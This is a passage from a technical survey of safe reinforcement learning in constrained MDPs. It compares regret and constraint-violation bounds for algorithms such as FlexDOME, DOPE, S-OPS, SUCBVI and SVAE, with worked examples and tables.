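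The margin lowers the reward by up to Hεₖ/ρ per episode. Adding up k^(−1/6) over K episodes gives about 1.2K^(5/6), which leads to the strong regret bound. Zuo and colleagues find that no other decay rates do better within their analysis.

The large constant hidden in the "near-constant" violation bound is a serious weakness. While the margin is larger than about half the Slater margin, the analysis assumes the worst possible violation, H per episode. The number of episodes in this phase grows at least as fast as H⁹, which is a billion for ten-step episodes.

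### What the FlexDOME experiments test

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, five actions, five steps and one limit, averaging five runs. Reward and safety conflicted, as in the simulation by Müller and colleagues. When the learner also had to estimate the limit from noisy readings, FlexDOME was the only method whose policies stayed close to zero violation. The plain primal-dual method and UOpt-RPGPD oscillated, and their strong violation kept growing. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME was again safer but lost slightly more reward than UOpt-RPGPD. Removing the regularization made FlexDOME oscillate severely.

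In these runs, the theoretical margin was multiplied by 10⁻⁵ because the unscaled margin would have been too large to use. An episode has five steps, so the constrained total can't exceed 5. Even if the problem-dependent constant in the margin's formula were only 1, the unscaled margin would be above 5 for roughly the first 40 million episodes (with δ = 0.05), and no policy could meet the tightened limit. The experiments are good evidence that damping and a small margin work well together, but they don't test the theorem, which no longer applies after the scaling.

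### Guarantees for the final policy

A bound of order √K on strong violation makes bad episodes rare, but the last episode could still be bad. This matters if a designer stops training and deploys the current policy. The usual alternative is to deploy one drawn at random from all past policies. Lu and colleagues object that this requires storing every policy, and that the one drawn may break the limit badly even if the average does not.

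FlexDOME has a separate theorem for the current policy. If the step size, weight and margin are fixed according to a target ε, then after order ln(1/ε)/ε⁴ episodes the policy is within order ε of the best reward and has no violation. This rate looks too fast for an unknown environment. If the estimation error in episode k is about 1/√k, the paper's own formulas give an error of order √ε after that many episodes, so the theorem seems not to account for the need to explore.

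Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, do include exploration. They reduce the number of episodes from the order of 1/ε¹⁴, which the analysis of Müller and colleagues implies, to 1/ε⁶. Most of the gain comes from the cap on the multiplier, which they fix at 2H(1 + ln A)/ρ, high enough that the regularized optimum never reaches it. The constraint violation at that optimum is then exactly κ times the multiplier, as in the example, and the proof no longer needs a growing cap. The weight κ can be of order ε instead of ε², which makes the damping much faster.

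For ε = 0.1, this reduces the factor that depends on ε from 10¹⁴ to 10⁶, but the other factors come to about 10²² with 10 steps, 20 states, 5 actions and ρ = 1. In the paper's own small simulation, damping was visible within 15,000 policy updates.

Lu and colleagues study only the optimization problem, assuming that the learner can compute the exact value of any policy. They start from dual descent, which solves almost completely for the best policy before each update to the Lagrange multiplier. Without an entropy term, this would fail in the three-action example, because A, B and their mixtures are equally good at the optimal multiplier. The entropy term gives each multiplier a unique best policy, so the learner can recover a policy from the final multiplier.

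Their rates count policy updates for discounted problems, in which later rewards count for less:

| Method | Updates needed for accuracy ε | For ε = 0.01, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Dual descent, with the policy solved almost completely each time | 1/ε² | 10⁴ |
| One policy update per price change | 1/ε⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| The same, after solving the first policy problem accurately | 1/ε^3.5 | 10⁷ |

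With n policy updates per dual update and an accurate start, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ⁿ, so three policy updates reduce it to 2.375. Müller and colleagues needed order 1/ε¹⁰ updates for a known model with episodes of fixed length. The new rates show that much of the earlier slowness came from the analysis and the choice of updates. They are not regret bounds, and nobody has yet extended them to a learner that must explore.

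The final table gives the rates for unknown environments and omits logarithms and all factors other than K and ε. "Margin needed" means that the designer must supply the margin of some strictly safe policy, though not the policy itself.

| Algorithm | Work | Strong regret | Strong violation | Margin needed | Guarantee for the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (linear program) | Efroni and colleagues | √K | √K | No | None |
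| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Efroni and colleagues | No bound | No bound | Yes | None |
| Regularized primal-dual | Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | Yes | Near-optimal, for a planned K |
| UOpt-RPGPD | Kitamura and colleagues | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | Yes | Converges to the optimum |
| CPD-PO | Stradi and colleagues | √K | √K | Yes | None |
| OMDPD | Zhu and colleagues | No bound (ordinary regret √K) | √K | No | None |
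| FlexDOME | Zuo and colleagues | K^(5/6) | Near-constant | Yes | Near-optimal and safe, for a chosen ε |
| Regularized, with a fixed cap | Tran and colleagues | No bound | No bound | Yes | Within ε after 1/ε⁶ episodes |

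## Zero violation starting from a known safe policy

To avoid all unsafe episodes, a learner needs a baseline policy π₀ whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin d. The learner can play only the baseline until it can certify a better policy from the data, as in the first three algorithms below, or it can mix the baseline with uncertified policies from the first episode, as in the later ones.

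### OptPess-LP: waiting for certified policies

OptPess-LP, from Liu and colleagues, plans with the observed transition frequencies, as OptCMDP-bonus does, but raises the cost estimates instead of lowering them. After n visits to a state and action at a given step, its confidence radius is β = √(Z/n), with Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ). Before each episode it does the following:

1. Add (1 + HS)β to each average cost. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The HS covers errors in the transition probabilities, because each of the S probabilities may be off by β and the costs that follow may total H.
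2. Compute the baseline's expected cost with these inflated costs. If the result is τ − d/2 or more, which is halfway between the baseline's true cost and the limit, play the baseline.
3. Otherwise, consider every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most τ, and play the one with the highest optimistic reward.

The third step solves a linear program with SAH variables. As long as the intervals hold, the inflation covers both kinds of error, so every policy that passes is safe. The learner doesn't need the baseline's exact cost, since a correct upper bound is enough.

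The learner can wait a long time before trying other actions. In the three-action example, with a million episodes and δ = 0.05, it plays only A for about 8,300 episodes, until A's pessimistic cost falls below 0.4. It then tries untested actions in only about 1% of episodes, because the algorithm doesn't cap its estimates at 1 and so gives an untested action a pessimistic cost of 9.

### Three sources of regret

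The regret proof treats the baseline phase separately and splits the rest into two parts.

During the baseline phase, the learner may lose up to H in every episode, so the proof must bound N, the number of these episodes. In each one, the baseline's pessimistic cost exceeds its true cost by at least d/2, because otherwise the learner would have passed the test and left the phase. Estimation errors over N episodes add up to about H²√(S³AN), so Nd/2 is at most of that order, and N is at most of order H⁴S³A/d² for margins up to 1. With 10 steps, 20 states, 5 actions and d = 1, H⁴S³A/d² is 400 million.

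After the baseline phase, the optimal policy π\* may still fail the test. The proof therefore dilutes it with the baseline, as in the argument for OPB, with two changes. Rewards can total H instead of 1, and only half of the margin is available because the learner also has to estimate the baseline's cost. If the pessimistic cost of π\* exceeds its true cost by w, the mixture passes when it plays π\* with probability

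γ = (d/2)/(w + d/2) = d/(d + 2w).

In the mixture, a policy is drawn at random before the episode, but some ordinary policy has the same occupancy measure in the estimated model, so that policy is feasible for the linear program.

To offset the dilution, the optimistic reward of π\* must exceed R(π\*) by 2wR(π\*)/d, which can be as much as 2wH/d. The reward bonus must therefore be about 2H/d times the cost inflation. Since w is at most 2(1 + HS) times the sum of the radii along an episode, the bonus contains the term 4H(1 + HS)β/d.

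With this bonus, the estimated value of the policy that OptPess-LP picks is always at least the true value of π\*. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the learner overestimates its own policy. The bonus is of order SH²/d times the radius, and the radii over all episodes add up to about H√(SAK). Multiplying these gives the main term of the regret bound, H³√(S³AK)/d.

For the same problem with a million episodes, the learner gives a reward bonus of about 450 to an action it has taken 10,000 times at the same state and step, although no mean reward exceeds 1. It also adds 10.9 to the action's cost estimate, which is more than the total cost of an episode can be.

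### DOPE and DOPE+: less inflation

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it stayed on its baseline for very long stretches. In one of their simulations, a wireless base station streams media to a device and chooses between a fast and a slow service at each of an episode's ten steps. The aim is to keep the device's buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. The baseline was the best policy for a limit of one use per episode on average. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly when the regret of their own algorithm, DOPE, had begun to level off.

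DOPE differs from OptPess-LP in two ways. First, it uses transition intervals of the same form as OptCMDP. The square roots of S probabilities sum to at most √S, so the inflation for transition errors is of order H√S radii instead of HS, and the regret bound falls by a factor of √S. Second, DOPE chooses the most favorable plausible transition model, as OptCMDP does, in addition to giving a reward bonus. These are the two forms of optimism in its full name, Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration.

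DOPE plays the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, of order H⁴S²A/d², or 20 million for the sizes above. In the simulations, DOPE never exceeded the limit, while OptCMDP learned faster but accumulated a large total violation. A less cautious baseline reduced DOPE's regret slightly.

DOPE+, from Yu and colleagues, reduces the dependence on the episode length H. An error in the transition probabilities matters only if the possible next states differ in expected future cost. If they don't, the errors cancel, because the true and assumed probabilities both sum to 1. DOPE nevertheless allows for a future cost of H at every step, while DOPE+ uses the variance of the future cost.

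That variance can be as large as H² at a single step, so a crude bound on its sum over an episode is H³. But if the first step determines whether the rest of the episode costs nothing or nearly H, the later steps add little variance. The variances at the individual steps are parts of the variance of the episode's total cost, which can't exceed H². Using this law of total variance, Yu and colleagues bound the sum by 2H². The estimation error depends on the square root of the variance, so it shrinks by a factor of √H, and the H³ in the regret bound becomes H^2.5. The baseline phase shrinks to order H³S²A/d², or 2 million episodes in the example.

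The constants offset some of this. DOPE+ multiplies the transition radii by 8√H where DOPE uses 2H, so its multiplier is smaller only for episodes of more than 16 steps. DOPE+ also adds terms, one of them very large. Yu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a three-state problem with 30 steps and 200,000 episodes. Neither broke the limit, and DOPE+ had lower regret. But with the printed formula, DOPE+ would still inflate each cost by more than 100,000 after 200,000 visits, so it could not have certified any policy. The simulation presumably used smaller constants.

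Yu and colleagues also correct an error in the analysis of DOPE. Once the baseline passes the pessimistic test, it has to keep passing, which requires that the inflation never rise as data accumulate. In DOPE it can rise, because it depends on the sum of the square roots of the observed next-state frequencies. If an action has led to the same next state 10,000 times, this sum is 1. If the next visit leads to a different state, the sum rises to about 1.01, while the extra visit narrows the intervals by only 0.005%. The correction replaces the sum with its largest possible value, √S, so that the inflation depends only on the number of visits. The order of the regret bound stays the same.

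Bura and colleagues inflate costs by H times the sum of the transition radii, but Yu and colleagues quote the formula with 2H instead of H. The proof appears to require 2H, because the true and the assumed probabilities can each differ from the observed frequency by a full radius, in opposite directions.

### S-OPS: mixing from the first episode

In S-OPS, Stradi and colleagues let the learner run uncertified policies in some episodes from the start. The candidate policy would be safe if the optimistic cost estimates were right. The pessimistic bound w on the candidate's expected cost uses the highest plausible costs and visit probabilities, and is capped at H. If w exceeds τ, the learner applies the mixing rule described earlier, playing the baseline for the whole episode with probability λ = (w − τ)/(w − τ + d) and the candidate otherwise.

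The expected cost is at most λ(τ − d) + (1 − λ)w, and the learner sets λ so that this bound equals τ. With several limits, the learner computes λ for each one the candidate might break and uses the largest.

The table applies the rule to the three-action example with B as the candidate and A as the baseline.

| Pessimistic cost of B (w) | Probability of the baseline (λ) | Probability of B | True expected cost | Expected reward |
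|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.471 | 0.571 |
| 0.95 | 0.692 | 0.308 | 0.485 | 0.585 |
| 0.92 | 0.677 | 0.323 | 0.494 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 (the true cost) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.600 |

Once w equals B's true cost, the rule produces the optimal mixture.

In a full run, even B's optimistic cost would eventually exceed 0.5, and the candidate would then have to be a mixture. Suppose it is the optimal mixture of A and B, with a true cost of 0.5 and a pessimistic cost of 0.55. Under the rule, the learner uses the baseline with probability 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 and earns 0.56. As w approaches 0.5, λ approaches zero and the learner stops using the baseline separately.

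The learner follows one policy for the whole episode because the expected cost is then the weighted average of the two policies' costs, whatever the transition probabilities are. This may not hold if the learner switches between policies at each step. For example, a car that starts to overtake under the candidate policy and then brakes under the baseline may be in more danger than under either policy alone.

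Because w never exceeds H, the candidate runs in at least a fraction d/H of episodes. With ten steps (H = 10) and d = 1, it runs in at least one episode in ten from the start.

The time spent on the baseline is also the key to the regret bound. Rearranging the rule gives

λd = (1 − λ)(w − τ).

The candidate looks safe under optimistic estimates, so w − τ is at most the gap between its pessimistic and optimistic costs. The right-hand side multiplies that gap by the probability of running the candidate, which is also the probability of collecting the data that narrow the gap. These weighted gaps sum to order √K, so the regret from playing the baseline is of order √K/d.

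This improved argument is from Zuo and Stradi. The original analysis bounded the gaps without their weights and then used 1 − λ ≥ d/H, which introduced a second factor of H/d. Removing that factor makes the main term a hundred times smaller for ten steps and d = 0.1. The algorithm is essentially unchanged.

### MA-OPS: finding a better baseline safely

S-OPS uses the same baseline for the whole run, so a narrow margin slows it throughout. MA-OPS, from Zuo and Stradi, first looks for a policy with a wider margin and then runs S-OPS with that policy as the baseline. During the search it repeats four steps:

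1. Find the policy with the widest margin under optimistic estimates. This margin is an upper bound on the unknown Slater margin ρ.
2. If d is at least half this upper bound, keep the original baseline and end the search.
3. Otherwise, compute a pessimistic lower bound on the new policy's margin. If it is at least half the upper bound, adopt the new policy as the baseline and end the search.
4. If neither test succeeds, run the new policy for one episode, playing the original baseline as often beforehand as the S-OPS rule requires, and update the estimates.

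Either way, the final baseline has a known margin of at least ρ/2.

Leaving out the size of the problem, the gap between the two bounds after n exploratory episodes is about 1/√n. The search ends when this falls below about ρ/2, after on the order of 1/ρ² exploratory episodes. The gaps up to that point add up to about √n, or 1/ρ. Each exploratory episode requires at most gap/d baseline episodes on average, so the whole search takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes. S-OPS then adds regret of order √K/ρ, for a total of

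√K/ρ + 1/(dρ),

which matches a lower bound from the same paper up to logarithmic factors.

Action C shows when this helps. Its cost is 0, so its true margin is ρ = 0.5. Suppose A's cost is 0.3, but the designer can establish only that it is at most 0.48, so the known margin is d = 0.02. During the search, the learner can stop as soon as the radius for C's cost is 1/6, because the interval then places C's margin between 0.33 and 0.67. That takes about 700 tries of C, with a million episodes and the intervals used earlier for this example. After about the first 80 tries, C is certified as safe and the learner no longer needs A to try it.

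The table compares baselines for two candidates: B before any data, and the optimal mixture when its pessimistic cost is 0.55.

| Baseline | Known margin | Probability of B at w = 1 | Probability of the baseline at w = 0.55 | Reward lost per episode at w = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cost known to be at most 0.48 | 0.02 | 4% | 71% | 0.143 |
| C, after the search | 0.33 | 40% | 13% | 0.078 |
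| A, cost known to be 0.3 | 0.20 | 29% | 20% | 0.040 |

Switching to C lets the learner explore B ten times as often and roughly halves the reward it loses with the second candidate. But the last row is better still, because A earns 0.4 and C earns nothing. MA-OPS would still switch to C in that case, because it compares only margins and 0.2 is less than half of 0.5. Its regret bound allows for a baseline that earns nothing. A designer with a good baseline and a moderate margin may do better with plain S-OPS. Measuring the baseline's cost more precisely would also help, if it can be done safely.

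### Comparing the bounds

The next table gives the regret bounds for one limit and margins up to 1, without constants or logarithms. The two columns of values use 10 steps, 20 states, 5 actions, d = 0.25 and ρ = 1.

| Algorithm | Work | Main term | Term that does not grow with K | Main term, value | Other term, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Liu and colleagues | H³√(S³AK)/d | H⁵S³A/d² | 800,000√K | 64 billion |
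| DOPE | Bura and colleagues | H³S√(AK)/d | Not stated | 179,000√K | – |
| DOPE+ | Yu and colleagues | H^2.5 S√(AK)/d | H⁵S³A/d² | 57,000√K | 64 billion |
| S-OPS, improved analysis | Zuo and Stradi | H³S√(AK)/d | H⁴S³A/d | 179,000√K | 1.6 billion |
| MA-OPS | Zuo and Stradi | H³S√(AK)/ρ | H⁵S³A/(dρ) | 45,000√K | 16 billion |

DOPE+ has a smaller main term than S-OPS, but its other term is 40 times larger. Regret can't exceed 10K in this problem, and the DOPE+ bound falls below that only after about 7 billion episodes, compared with about 600 million for S-OPS. MA-OPS has the smallest main term, but its bound doesn't drop below that of S-OPS until about 12 billion episodes. S-OPS and MA-OPS also allow rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, while the other three assume fixed distributions.

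### CV-OPS: when nobody knows a safe policy

Without a known safe policy, the learner has to accept some violation while it finds one. The CV-OPS algorithm of Stradi and colleagues searches for a strictly safe policy and then runs S-OPS with it.

One search procedure picks the policies, and a second picks the limit those policies exceed most. As both improve, the average policy's smallest margin over all the limits approaches ρ. With a single limit, the second procedure is unnecessary, and the search amounts to learning to keep the cost low.

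The learner stops when the margin it has accumulated is large compared with the possible losses of the two procedures and the noise in its observations. With high probability, its estimate of the margin is then at least ρ/2 and no larger than the true margin of the average policy. This average policy, which draws one of the policies from the search at random, becomes the new baseline. Some of those policies may be unsafe on their own, but the baseline counts as safe because its expected cost is averaged over the draw.

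The search lasts at most C⁴/ρ⁴ episodes, where C combines the regret constants of the two procedures with several other terms, including 10H ln(1/δ). In the three-action example with δ = 0.05, that term alone makes the bound about 13 million episodes. Stradi and colleagues note that the bound would improve to C²/ρ² if the first procedure's regret had no logarithmic factor, in which case the same term would contribute only about 3,600 episodes.

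The fourth power seems avoidable even with the logarithm. The search has to continue until the accumulated margin, about ρt after t episodes, exceeds roughly C√(t ln t). Solving for t gives a search length of order C²/ρ² times a logarithm. Since each search episode can exceed the limit by at most H, the bound on strong violation would shrink by the same factor as the search length.

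## Limits that apply at every step

A learner with zero violation can still take dangerous actions, because its expected cost averages over the steps of an episode and over its own coin tosses. A step-wise limit removes both kinds of averaging. Every action the learner takes must have a mean cost of at most τ, which in this setting applies to a single step and lies between 0 and 1. Step-wise violation adds up the excesses:

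Σₖ Σₕ max{0, cₕ(s, a) − τ},

where s and a are the state and action at step h of episode k.

Suppose an episode has two steps with mean costs of 0.1 and 0.9. The expected total is 1, so the policy satisfies a limit of 1 per episode. Under a limit of 0.5 per step, the second step is 0.4 over, and the first step's lower cost does not offset the excess. After 900 episodes, the strong violation is zero and the step-wise violation is 360. Randomizing between actions does not offset an excess either. In the three-action example, the optimal mixture plays B about 300 times in 900 episodes, which gives a step-wise violation of about 120. The limit applies to mean costs, so the realized cost of a single step can still exceed τ.

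The stricter limit makes planning easier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) points out that the limit turns the task into an ordinary problem in which each state has its own list of allowed actions. Different branches no longer share a constraint budget, so a planner that knows these lists can work backward from the last step without a linear program or a Lagrange multiplier.

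### The safe subgraph

An action with a low immediate cost can lead to a state that has no safe actions. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* defines the safe actions by working backward. At the last step, an action is safe if its mean cost is at most τ. At earlier steps, every state the action can lead to must also have at least one safe action. The safe actions and the states they connect form the safe subgraph.

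The table applies this rule to a three-step drive with a limit of 0.5.

| Step | State | Action | Mean cost | Can lead to | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Town | Park | 0.1 | – | Yes |
| 3 | Cliff edge | Reverse | 0.7 | – | No, too costly |
| 3 | Cliff edge | Wait | 0.9 | – | No, too costly |
| 2 | Village | Drive on | 0.2 | Town | Yes |
| 2 | Icy slope | Brake | 0.3 | Cliff edge | No, nothing is safe at the cliff edge |
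| 2 | Icy slope | Accelerate | 0.8 | Town | No, too costly |
| 1 | Start | Valley road | 0.1 | Village | Yes |
| 1 | Start | Mountain pass | 0.1 | Village (90%), icy slope (10%) | No, nothing is safe on the icy slope |

A driver who takes the pass, brakes on ice and reverses at the edge has an expected total cost of 0.47, far below the 1.5 allowed by three steps at the limit. The pass is still unsafe, and would be even if the chance of reaching the slope were one in a million. If every available action carries some tiny risk of this kind, no policy is safe and the theory doesn't apply.

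### SUCBVI: learning which states to avoid

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, assume only that some safe policy exists. In their model, costs depend on the state alone. Before each episode, their algorithm, SUCBVI, does the following:

1. Compute a lower estimate of every state's cost, and mark the state as unsafe if this estimate is above τ.
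2. For each state, action and step, list the next states observed so far.
3. Work backward through these lists to find the actions that might still be safe.
4. Plan optimistically for reward using only those actions. In a state with none left, ignore the costs.

At the start the lists are empty, so every action looks safe. With T = HK for the total number of steps, the step-wise violation is of order

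√(ST) + S²AH².

The first term comes from states whose costs the learner has underestimated. A state that passes the test exceeds the limit by at most about 1/√n after n visits, and these excesses add up to √(ST). The second term comes from transitions the learner has not seen before. After one of these, the learner may be in unsafe states for the rest of the episode, which adds a violation of up to H. There are at most S²AH such transitions.

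For 10 steps, 20 states, 5 actions and a million episodes, the first term is about 14,000 and the second, which comes from the surprises, is 200,000. The second term remains larger until the number of episodes, K, reaches 200 million. If each action has at most three possible next states, the same argument reduces the second term to 30,000.

If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some gap, the first term becomes S divided by that gap, or 200 for a gap of 0.1. Xiong and colleagues describe this version as independent of T, although their proof retains a factor of ln K.

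The regret bound is √(H³SAT) in the paper's abstract but √(H²SAT) in its theorem. The larger bound, which equals H²√(SAK), follows from the algorithm because the algorithm counts transitions separately for each step.

No algorithm with low regret can guarantee a constraint violation below about √(ST) in the worst case. Suppose the learner can choose among about S/2 destinations. One is safe and earns nothing. The others earn 1 per step, and each has a cost of either τ, which is the limit, or τ + Δ. The learner needs about 1/Δ² steps at a destination to tell which cost it has, and violates the limit by Δ at each step if the cost is τ + Δ. Checking all the destinations can therefore produce a violation of about S/Δ, which is √(ST) when Δ is about √(S/T). A learner that doesn't check them loses most of the reward whenever one that earns 1 has cost τ.

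A limit can also make reward harder to learn. In another construction by Xiong and colleagues, an unsafe state earns slightly more than any other, so an unconstrained learner soon settles there. A learner that has to avoid that state must compare safe options that are almost equally good. If the constrained learner's violation is at most of order √T, its regret is at least of order √(HST) in some environment, while the unconstrained learner's regret grows only as T^(1/4). Ignoring other factors, over 100 million steps the constrained learner's regret would be at least 10,000, compared with 100 for the unconstrained learner.

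Xiong and colleagues also consider a learner that explores before it has a reward function. Their SRF-UCRL algorithm has the same order of violation while it explores. Afterward, given any reward function, it can find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and whose expected step-wise violation is at most ε per episode. The number of episodes it needs grows as 1/ε².

### SVAE: regret that depends on the problem

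*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* presents SVAE (Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration), an algorithm that allows costs to depend on the action and the step as well as the state. SVAE finds candidate actions as SUCBVI does, using lower cost estimates and observed next states. With high probability, the candidates always include every truly safe action. SVAE then plans backward from the last step, choosing only among the candidates. It adds a reward bonus that is smaller where the observed rewards and the estimated values of the next states vary little.

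SVAE does not use variance to narrow the cost intervals, because an action whose cost has been constant so far may still have a rare, very high cost. The paper proves that any valid test needs some margin of error even when the observed variance is zero. But the margin it proves necessary shrinks as 1/n, and SVAE's reward bonus already includes a term of that size, so the proof doesn't rule out variance-based cost intervals that include such a term.

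The regret is of order

√(SAH · min{V, K·Var\*}) + S√(AH³ · min{K, C}) + S²AH².

Var\* is the largest variance in total reward under any safe policy. V is the variance the learner encounters, counted in each episode until the first unsafe action. C measures how hard it is to rule out unsafe actions at the states that safe policies can reach.

An action that exceeds the limit by Δ contributes 1/Δ² to C. If an action is unsafe only because of where it leads, its contribution is the difficulty of recognizing the bad next state, divided by the probability of reaching that state. (If there are several bad next states, the easiest one counts.)

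In the driving example, the two actions at the cliff edge contribute 1/0.2² + 1/0.4² = 31. Braking on the slope always leads to the cliff edge, so braking's difficulty is also 31. Accelerating adds 1/0.3² = 11, which brings the slope's difficulty to 42. The pass leads to the slope in one drive out of ten, so C is about 420. If it led there in only one drive out of a hundred, C would be about 4,200.

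A simulation in the paper shows the same effect. An attractive action could lead to a state with no safe way forward. As the probability of reaching that state fell from 40% to 5% across the tests, the average number of times SVAE took the action before ruling it out rose from 117 to 932. The step-wise violation stayed at 9.29 because the learner needed the same number of visits to the bad state in each test.

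SVAE has to work backward from later steps to judge earlier actions. In a five-step problem, a version that judged each action only by its own cost kept entering a dangerous branch after it had identified the danger at the end, about 9,910 times in 10,000 episodes. Its violation was 1,994, compared with 12 for SVAE.

SVAE's violation is of order H√(SAK) + S²AH². For a million episodes of the problem above, the first term is 100,000. This is seven times SUCBVI's first term, because the learner cannot pool cost data across actions and steps. If every excess is at least Δ, the first term becomes SAH/Δ, up to logarithmic factors.

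### How a limit can make learning easier

A limit can remove random branches. Suppose one action always leads to state X, while a gamble leads to X or Y with equal probability. The learner earns 1 in X. In Y it can choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0. The rewards and transitions stay fixed, and only the costs change:

| Actions over the limit | What a safe policy does | Reward | Variance |
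|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions in Y | Goes straight to X | Always 1 | 0 |
| The direct route to X, and the action in Y that earns 1 | Gambles, and earns 0 in Y | 1 or 0, equally likely | 1/4 |

In the first row, the limit rules out the gamble, which removes all the randomness. If several of these choices are made in sequence, each choice of the second kind adds 1/4 to Var\*. More generally, when rewards are not noisy, Var\* is at most a quarter of the number of random branches along a safe path, multiplied by the square of the largest difference in value between the possible next states.

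When Var\* is zero, SVAE's regret in a given problem grows only logarithmically with K, even if the unsafe parts of the environment are highly random. The bound includes C because the learner still has to find out which parts are unsafe. In the worst case, when C is larger than K, the bound is of order S√(AH³K), or about 1,400√K for the sizes above, compared with 1,000√K for SUCBVI.

The paper's lower bound has two terms, √(SAHK·Var\*) and √(SAH · min{K, C}). The variance term matches the upper bound. The other term is smaller than the corresponding term in the upper bound by a factor of H√S, and the proof covers only problems in which C is at most SAH/64. In that range, the upper bound's term in C is smaller than S²AH². The theorem therefore proves that ruling out unsafe actions adds regret, but not how fast that added regret must grow in hard problems.

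The experiments provide little evidence that adapting to variance helps. In the tests designed to measure this benefit, SVAE made only about one fewer mistake in 10,000 episodes than a version that always assumed the largest possible transition variance. Those tests used reward bonuses at 0.3% of their theoretical size. On a simulated navigation task, SVAE's strong regret was 45% lower than SUCBVI's and its violation was 8% lower, with bonuses at 0.03% and 0.1% of their theoretical size, respectively.

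### Avoiding every unsafe step

SUCBVI and SVAE discover dangerous states by reaching them. A learner that must never take an unsafe step needs to know more in advance.

Amani and colleagues assume that the learner knows a safe action and its cost in every state. The learner therefore never reaches a state without a safe action, and it can check each step separately. They use a linear MDP, where rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all weighted sums of known features of the state and action. Suppose the safe action has features (1, 0) and a cost of 0.2, and the limit is 0.5. An action with features (1, y) costs 0.2 + wy, so the learner only has to estimate w. If it initially knows that w is at most 1, it can safely choose y up to 0.3. Once it has learned from data that w is at most 0.4, it can choose y up to 0.75.

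As in the linear bandits described earlier, all actions between the safe one and any other must be available, a condition called star convexity. Xiong and colleagues note that tabular problems don't satisfy it, because nothing lies between two separate actions. With m features, the regret is of order H³√(m³K) divided by the safe action's margin. If the learner doesn't know the safe action's cost, it must first play that action between 16 ln(K)/margin² and 64 ln(K)/margin² times for each state and step. With a margin of 0.2 and a million episodes, this is about 5,500 to 22,000 times, which is impractical when there are many states.

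*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) allows states with no safe action. The learner must start with one known safe subgraph, including the cost of a transition at each of its steps. It must also be given the set of next states each action can lead to, though not their probabilities. Without this information, the learner may enter a dangerous state it had not counted as a possible outcome, or may never try the best action because it wrongly counted a dangerous state as a possible outcome.

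The LSVI-NEW algorithm explores only the known subgraph at first. It then works backward, using upper estimates of cost so that every action it allows is safe with high probability. Extra reward bonuses steer it toward actions that reduce uncertainty about costs at the current step, at later steps and at the first step. The analysis also requires star convexity and an assumption that similar actions have similar rewards and consequences. Without the second assumption, a safe action close to the best one could still earn far less.

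The regret is again of order H³√(m³K)/Δ, where Δ is the margin of the known subgraph minus an allowance for how much the cost can vary among an action's possible next states. The lower bound is the larger of mH√K and H/Δ², up to constants. So a small margin must increase regret, but the bound doesn't establish that the √K term needs a factor of 1/Δ. The initial phase is also long. With 10 features, 10 steps, a 5% failure probability and every unspecified constant set to 1, it takes up the whole run unless K exceeds about 1.3 billion.

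*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* describes two later works on linear MDPs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2024) assume that every state has a safe action at every step, but the learner need not know which one. They bound the step-wise violation instead of ruling it out. In *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use known safe actions or policies to satisfy the limit with high probability.

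| Work | Model | Assumption about safe actions | Step-wise violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Tabular, costs depend on the state | Some safe policy exists | √(ST) + S²AH² |
| *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* | Tabular, costs depend on state, action and step | Some safe policy exists | H√(SAK) + S²AH² |
| Wei and colleagues | Linear MDP | Every state has a safe action, which may be unknown | Bounded |
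| Amani and colleagues | Linear MDP | The learner knows a safe action in every state | None, with high probability |
| Roknilamouki and colleagues | Linear MDP | The learner knows safe actions or policies | None, with high probability |
| Shi and colleagues | Linear mixture (features also depend on the next state) | The learner knows a safe subgraph and all possible next states | None, with high probability |

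## Guarantees for large state spaces

Tabular bounds grow with the number of states S, which makes them useless for most practical problems. A robot with ten sensor readings, each rounded to ten levels, has ten billion states. With 10 steps per episode and 5 actions, the OptCMDP bound H²S√(AK) would be uninformative for the first 5 × 10²² episodes. The learner almost never visits the same state twice, so its confidence interval for any one state hardly narrows. Using data from one state in another requires information about how the two are alike.

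### Linear MDPs

Amani and colleagues used a linear MDP for step-wise limits. In this model, rewards, costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of n features φ(s, a). (From here on, n is the number of features, not visits.) In symbols,

rₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θₕ, cₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a)·ωₕ and Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μₕ(s′).

The learner knows the features φ but not the weights θ, ω and μ. Suppose a vehicle can drive at any speed x from 0 (slow) to 1 (fast), with features (1 − x, x). Driving at x = 0.25 has the same mean reward, mean cost and distribution of next states as driving at speed 0 with probability 75% and at speed 1 otherwise.

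If V(s′) is the expected future cost from state s′, the expected future cost after taking action a in state s is

Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = φ(s, a)·Σ μₕ(s′) V(s′).

The last sum is a list of n numbers, however many states there are. For any policy, the learner therefore needs only n weights per step to predict future cost and another n to predict future reward. A tabular problem is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, so n = SA.

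### An optimistic primal-dual algorithm

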